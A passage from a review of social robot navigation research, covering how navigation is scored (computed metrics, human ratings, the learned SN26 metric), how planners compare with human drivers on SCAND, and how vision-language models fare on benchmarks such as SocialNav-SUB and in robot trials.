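| Only the robot avoids | 4.91 | 1 | 0 |
| Both avoid | 3.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On this measure, Robot A would score 0 and Robot B would score 1, however early the person jumped. This improves on the older metrics for this kind of encounter. But Wenzel and Probst tested it only on two simulated agents and collected no ratings, so it is still unclear whether people prefer robots that take more responsibility. A higher score also may not suit every robot, since a crash cart, for example, should probably leave most of the avoiding to others.

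### The trouble with ratings

Computed metrics miss a lot, but relying on ratings alone also has problems. Besides being costly, ratings depend on the rater's culture and on what the rater wants from the robot. Someone waiting for a package cares whether it arrives, while a passer-by may care only about not being startled.

People also change as they get used to a robot, as they did with the turn signals in the hallway at Austin. Participants in the symposium reported that staff who worked with the robots every day forgave the most errors, robot researchers fewer, and newcomers the fewest. Some described robots that had a good safety record around their developers and then collided with visitors. The developers had apparently learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. A team that tests a robot on its own members may therefore get ratings that are too high and a collision count that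 is too low.

Finally, researchers have not agreed on how to combine the measures. Francis and colleagues conclude that no single metric is best and that the right choice depends on the use. That is sensible advice for a company with one robot and one building, but it doesn't help much with comparing robots across the field.

### Learning the score from people

The weights can be learned from ratings. Francis and his co-authors favoured this in principle, but at the time no learned metric could score a whole trip. Francis and Xiao later helped to build one that could, SN26. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

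The team collected 182 real and 4,245 simulated robot trips, and made further versions by removing walls. Raters watched each trip as a video from above, with a description of what the robot was doing, and scored it on a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). The same trip could appear with different descriptions, so the data show how a robot's task affects how people rate its driving. The team kept 22 of the 49 raters, dropping those who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or gave ratings too far from the average. The remaining ratings covered 4,402 trips.

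A neural network then learned to predict the ratings from the robot's movements, a set of standard metrics and the description. A language model had first turned the description into numbers for qualities such as urgency and risk. On trips held back from training, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ratings. The strongest correlation for any single standard metric was about 0.42 in absolute value. Path efficiency, on which Robot A beat Robot B, had a correlation of only about 0.1.

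The comparison somewhat favours the network, which combines many of the standard metrics but is tested against each one alone. A better baseline would be a simple weighted sum of the metrics, fitted to the same ratings. Still, the result is good evidence that path efficiency alone is a very weak predictor of what people think of a robot's driving.

The network's average error was 0.16 on the slider, but much of this may reflect disagreement between raters. On the control questions, which many people answered, its predictions differed from the mean rating by an average of only 0.05.

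SN26 also weights factors differently depending on context, much as the crash cart example requires. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher during a fire, the slowest trips scored close to zero. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, high speed lowered the score, and the robot had to keep farther from people to score well. Context mattered less across the whole test set, where removing the information about urgency and preferred speed raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues attribute this partly to inconsistent numbers from the language model.

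For now, SN26 covers only trips to a destination in indoor spaces about 6 to 10 metres across. Its raters watched from above and never met the robot, so they might well have missed the foot at the blind corner. Dropping raters with unusual opinions removes careless answers, but it may also remove real differences in taste, which would matter a great deal for a metric meant to work across cultures.

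### Have other researchers adopted the guidelines?

Francis and colleagues also proposed shared software to calculate the standard metrics in the same way for any simulator, robot or dataset. Each team would only have to convert its data into a common format. The confusion over personal space compliance shows why this would be useful. They were still developing the software in the journal version of February 2025, and there is no sign of a finished release or wide use since.

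*SocRATES* (Marpally, Goyal and Soh, 2024) uses scenario cards as the model for a tool that turns a short description of a place and a task into a simulated encounter. This takes about 43 seconds and costs less than 30 cents with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. When the user sketched the desired encounter, 73% of first attempts were usable, compared with 30% for a simpler way of prompting the model. Without a sketch, 55% were usable. In most failures, simulated people did the wrong thing or took unsuitable paths. Newer language models would probably make these mistakes less often.

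Competitions have been slower to include people's opinions. *The RoboSense Challenge 2025* (2025) scored navigation among people by success rate, SPL and personal space compliance. Weighted equally, these measures would give the two invented robots almost the same score, with 0.98 for Robot A and just over 0.98 for Robot B.

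## How close do planners and AI models come to human behaviour and judgement?

Comparing a robot's choices with a human driver's takes less effort than asking people to rate the robot, and the SCAND team evaluated its own planner this way. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (Raj, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which Stone and Xiao co-authored, used the SCAND recordings to test whether ordinary planners perform as poorly around people as researchers often assume.

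### Matching the drivers

The researchers gave each planner the robot's sensor data from moments in the SCAND drives, and a goal 10 metres ahead on the driver's path. They called the planned route socially compliant if its Hausdorff distance from the driver's route (the largest gap between the two) was below a threshold. They tested move_base and three planners that account for people, all with default settings.

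Surprisingly, move_base did best, staying within 1 metre of the driver's route in over 80% of cases. In roughly 5% of cases, the planners were more than 3 metres off. The team looked at 50 of these large misses and found that the situations often called for reasoning the planners lack. For example, a robot that has to get through a queue should approach carefully and expect people to make room.

The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. It probably includes many moments when nobody was in the way and any sensible planner would have gone straight. A metre is also a large difference when passing a pedestrian. In the invented corridor example, if Robot B had moved aside 0.9 metres instead of 1, Robot A's path would have counted as a match for it, even though Robot A made the person jump. The measure also ignores timing, so a robot that waits for someone to cross can get the same score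 as one that cuts them off.

The result still suggests that engineers don't need to replace a classical planner everywhere. The other three planners may have kept farther from people than the drivers did, so the result doesn't show that they are less considerate than move_base.

Raj and colleagues also trained a planner on SCAND by behaviour cloning. Its routes were closer to the drivers' than those of move_base on SCAND drives held back from training. But it did much worse on new recordings of encounters staged in a laboratory, while move_base did about as well as before.

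### When to hand over

The team therefore combined move_base with the cloned planner. They split the SCAND data into moments where move_base had matched the driver and moments where it hadn't. They trained a classifier to tell these apart and trained the cloned planner only on the mismatches. On the robot, move_base drives unless the classifier predicts a mismatch, in which case the cloned planner takes over.

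Switching between planners on a real robot required two more rules. The robot chooses a planner by a vote over the classifier's recent predictions, so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth. If it gets too close to any obstacle, the classical planner, move_base, takes control for a set time. The learned planner can therefore move the robot aside early, but the classical planner handles the closest part of an encounter. The researchers tuned these rules by hand for each robot and location.

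They tested the hybrid on a Jackal at George Mason and a Spot at Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario, and each encountered every planner five times. The table shows their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | move_base | Cloned planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, frontal approach | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
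| Spot, frontal approach | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid had the highest average in four of the six rows and was close behind move_base in the other two. Its main advantage is consistency, because each of the other planners did badly in at least one case. Combining planners can help, as in the Jackal's frontal approach, where move_base alone passed very close to the person. The cloned planner alone avoided the person but then drifted toward the wall until a researcher stepped in. The hybrid used the cloned planner to move aside early and move_base to reach the goal.

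The evidence that the handover itself helps is weaker. In the Jackal's intersection and doorway trials, the classifier mostly selected move_base, so similar scores are to be expected there. The reported significance tests compare all three planners at once, so they don't establish that the hybrid beats move_base in particular.

The trials also make SCAND's original user study look less conclusive. People in that study rated Spot's cloned planner far above move_base. In the trials, which used a different cloned planner and different questions, move_base scored slightly higher in Spot's frontal approach.

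### Questions about a crowded scene

The large misses suggest that a robot sometimes has to understand what people are doing. Vision-language models (VLMs) might supply that understanding. Munje, Tang and colleagues, again including Stone, tested this in *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) by asking VLMs about SCAND scenes.

The team picked 60 difficult scenes, favouring large crowds, people close to the robot and drives in which the robot moved sideways a lot. Each scene contains 1 to 13 people, with an average of 6.65. Each clip lasts 2.5 seconds, and the model sees it as ten images. Numbered circles mark the people, and a bird's-eye view shows their estimated positions.

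The benchmark has 4,968 multiple-choice questions of three kinds:

- space, such as whether person 2 is ahead of the robot, behind it or to one side
- motion, such as whether person 2 ends up closer to the robot
- social interaction, such as whether the robot is avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering person 2

The team recruited 153 people in the United States to answer the same questions from the same images, with at least five people per scene. Their answers are the standard for the models.

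Suppose that N people answer a question, n of them give the same answer as the model, and m of them give the most common answer. The two scores for that question are

Probability of agreement = n / N

Consensus-weighted agreement = n / m

The benchmark averages each score over all questions. If four of five people say "yes", a model that answers "yes" scores 4/5 = 0.8 for agreement and 4/4 = 1.0 for weighted agreement. A model that answers "no" scores 1/5 = 0.2 and 1/4 = 0.25. If people split three to two, the minority answer scores 0.4 and 0.67. Weighted agreement therefore penalises a model less when people disagree.

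Munje and colleagues compared the models with three baselines. The human consensus always gives the most common answer, so its weighted score is 1.0 by definition. The average participant's score measures how often one person agrees with the others. The third baseline is a program that applies a few hand-written rules to people's estimated positions. For example, if a person's path crosses the robot's line to the goal, the program answers that the robot is avoiding them.

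| | Weighted agreement, all questions | Agreement, all questions | Space | Motion | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human consensus | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Rule-based program | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average participant | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
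| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best among the models. It agreed with people slightly more often than the average participant did, but less often than the simple program.

On 6% of questions, o4-mini gave an answer that none of the participants had given. The figure was 24% for GPT-4o and 34% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open model that can run locally. These answers are more clearly mistakes than answers that only a minority of participants gave.

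Part of the difficulty was working out where people were and how they were moving. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 the human consensus answers about space and motion, its agreement on whether a person was affecting the robot rose from 0.64 to 0.78. One of those answers was whether the person was in the robot's way, which nearly decides the question. When the team allowed for this, the gains were smaller but remained.

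Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores apply to the VLMs of 2024 and 2025 and are not a guide to what current ones can do.

### When the usual answer is "not considering"

In *STARS*, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues, including Stone (2026), rescored three of these models' old answers on the benchmark rather than testing newer models. They mainly studied a small network that learns from the positions and movements of people and robots, which they used to predict what each pedestrian was doing in relation to the robot.

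One of their control experiments shows a weakness in the agreement score. They gave a classifier only the network's summary of the robot, which is the same for every pedestrian in a scene. The classifier never correctly identified anyone as avoiding or following the robot, but its agreement with people was 0.618, higher than the 0.582 for o4-mini, which did identify some pedestrians of each kind. The classifier scored well because most pedestrians in these scenes are "not considering" the robot.

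The results differ on the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. This matters because a robot can ignore most people in a crowd but needs to notice the few who require a response. Averaged over avoiding, following and not considering, o4-mini scores 0.48 and the control classifier 0.29. Tsoi and colleagues' best network scored 0.50, but unlike o4-mini, it was trained on this task.

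### From answers to driving

Munje and colleagues also ran a test that was closer to driving. They marked several possible next positions on the image and asked three of the models to choose one. The models picked the human driver's position 34% to 37% of the time, and 42% to 47% of the time when the prompt included the human consensus about which people were in the way and how the robot should respond to them. Better understanding seems to help. The models still chose a different position more than half the time, but some of those positions may have been considerate too.

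Even this test uses recordings, so people can't react to the model's choice. On a moving robot, a correct answer may also come too late.

Xiao and others had already put a VLM on a robot. Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, used GPT-4V to advise a classical local planner, the same type that move_base uses. When the robot detected a person, a gesture or a door, it sent GPT-4V an image and a prompt with rules such as passing on the right. GPT-4V replied with a direction and a change of speed, which the system converted into a preferred speed v* and rate of turn ω*. The planner then chose the v and ω with the lowest total cost:

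C = α·C_goal + β·C_obstacle + γ·(w₁|v − v*| + w₂|ω − ω*|)

The last term penalizes departures from GPT-4V's advice, but the planner can still depart from it to avoid an obstacle. Song and colleagues chose this design because they considered it unsafe to rely on the VLM alone.

They tested it on a Turtlebot in four indoor scenarios, with 21 runs per method in each. Compared with the classical planner alone, GPT-4V's advice raised the average success rate by 27 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from one scenario, in which the robot had to respond to a person gesturing for it to stop. The classical planner used only lidar, so it could not recognise the gesture. The drop in collisions is better evidence that the advice helped, because it occurred in every scenario. The average collision rate, which includes cases in which a researcher had to step in, fell from 26% to 7%. People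 also gave the combined system the highest ratings.

However, GPT-4V took two to three seconds to answer. Someone walking at 1 metre per second covers two to three metres in that time, which may be most of a corridor encounter.

In *Social-LLaVA*, Payandeh, Song and colleagues (2025), again including Xiao, trained a smaller VLM specifically for social navigation. They used SNEI, the extension of SCAND, which they report contains over 40,000 human-written answers about 2,000 scenes, far more than the 810 conversations counted elsewhere. Fifteen judges rated the models' answers to 50 questions from 1 to 5. For the recommended action, Social-LLaVA averaged 4.19, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.46 and GPT-4V 2.77.

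In one example, a person approached the robot through a passage narrowed by a pillar. Social-LLaVA recommended stopping to give way, while the other two recommended going on, which would have blocked the person. However, the judges were rating written answers, not robot movement. For a demonstration on a robot, the team used a fixed rule to convert the model's words into "go straight", "turn left" or "turn right". They described the general problem of converting such descriptions into robot actions as unsolved.

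### Ladders, photographs and queues

In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the VLM choose between whole paths. (This is Anxing Xiao of the National University of Singapore, not Xuesu Xiao.) Their system predicts where people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds and finds three to six routes that avoid collisions. It draws these on the camera image, and the VLM picks the one that best fits social conventions. The robot keeps replanning while it waits for the answer, then follows whichever current route is closest to the chosen one, while a fast controller avoids pedestrians.

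GPT-4o was too slow for this, so the team trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5 7B, to make similar choices. They used 4,851 images from SCAND, but GPT-4o chose the paths, so the smaller model learned from GPT-4o's judgement rather than from what SCAND's drivers did.

The researchers compared their system with five others on a Spot robot. They staged four scenes, with three trials per system in each:

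- someone cleaning a glass wall from a ladder
- two people walking and talking, with a third walking alone
- one person photographing another
- a queue at a vending machine

In each scene, they defined a social zone that the robot should stay out of, such as the space between a photographer and the person posing. Their system reached the goal in all four scenes without entering a zone.

One comparison system, ViNT, is a navigation model trained on several large datasets, including SCAND. It often drove straight toward the goal and into the social zone. Beside the ladder, it spent an average of 12.3 seconds in the zone, over a quarter of its travel time. It also spent 3.4 seconds in the photographers' zone and 1.4 seconds between the people talking. At the queue, it stayed out of the zone but got stuck against a wall. Training partly on SCAND therefore doesn't guarantee considerate driving.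 These results are weaker evidence about SCAND itself, since it was only part of ViNT's training data.

VLM-Social-Nav did nearly as well as the new system at the ladder, but it failed to reach the goal in two scenes. In one, it stopped and turned on the spot in front of a pedestrian, blocking their way. It still recorded no time in the social zone, so that measure should be considered together with whether the robot reached the goal.

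The problem may have been how far ahead the system looked rather than how well the VLM interpreted the scene. When Fang and colleagues showed their own model only the first 1.2 metres of each path, it chose the same direction as VLM-Social-Nav in 33 of 37 cases. Predicting people's movements 2.4 seconds ahead also reduced the share of candidate paths that cut through a group from 39% to 9%, before the VLM was involved.

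These results are encouraging for combining a VLM with a planner, but the researchers ran only three trials per scene. They also decided in advance what counted as good behaviour and collected no ratings. Their model sees only the current image, so it can miss the end of a long queue when the end is out of view. Cai and colleagues still describe the link between a VLM's reasoning and the robot's motion as underexplored.

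### What if people disagree?

Most of these comparisons treat a person's choice as the right answer. Raj and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the driver's behaviour may not be the only acceptable one. A match therefore shows only that the robot did roughly what one considerate person did.

Having several people answer each question helps, because it shows how much they disagree. In SocialNav-SUB, even the most common answers matched only 74% of individual responses. People disagreed about facts as well as social judgements. The average participant's agreement with the others was only 0.46 on where a person was at the start of the clip. A good sensor could supply the right answer to that question, so matching the majority is a poor way to judge answers to it.

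There may be several reasonable answers to whether the robot should yield. Only two of the benchmark's 15 question types are about what the robot should do, and the rest are about what is happening or will happen. When people chose how the robot should respond to someone, participants' agreement averaged 0.53. For such questions, it would make more sense to score a model on whether a reasonable number of people accept its answer than on whether it gives the most popular one.

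Scores based on a single written answer do not show this disagreement. *SocialNav-MoE* (2025) reports that its small VLM scored 46.5% higher than GPT-4o on a measure of similarity to SNEI's annotations, which shows only that the small model's answers were closer to the annotators' than GPT-4o's were.

In an example from *E-SocialNav* (2026), the model recommends stopping where the annotator wrote "turn left at a slow speed". The researchers attribute the mismatch to a cautious bias in human annotation and to the difficulty of setting one social standard for everyone. They plan to ask people directly in user studies. The better answer probably depends on whether stopping would block someone's way.
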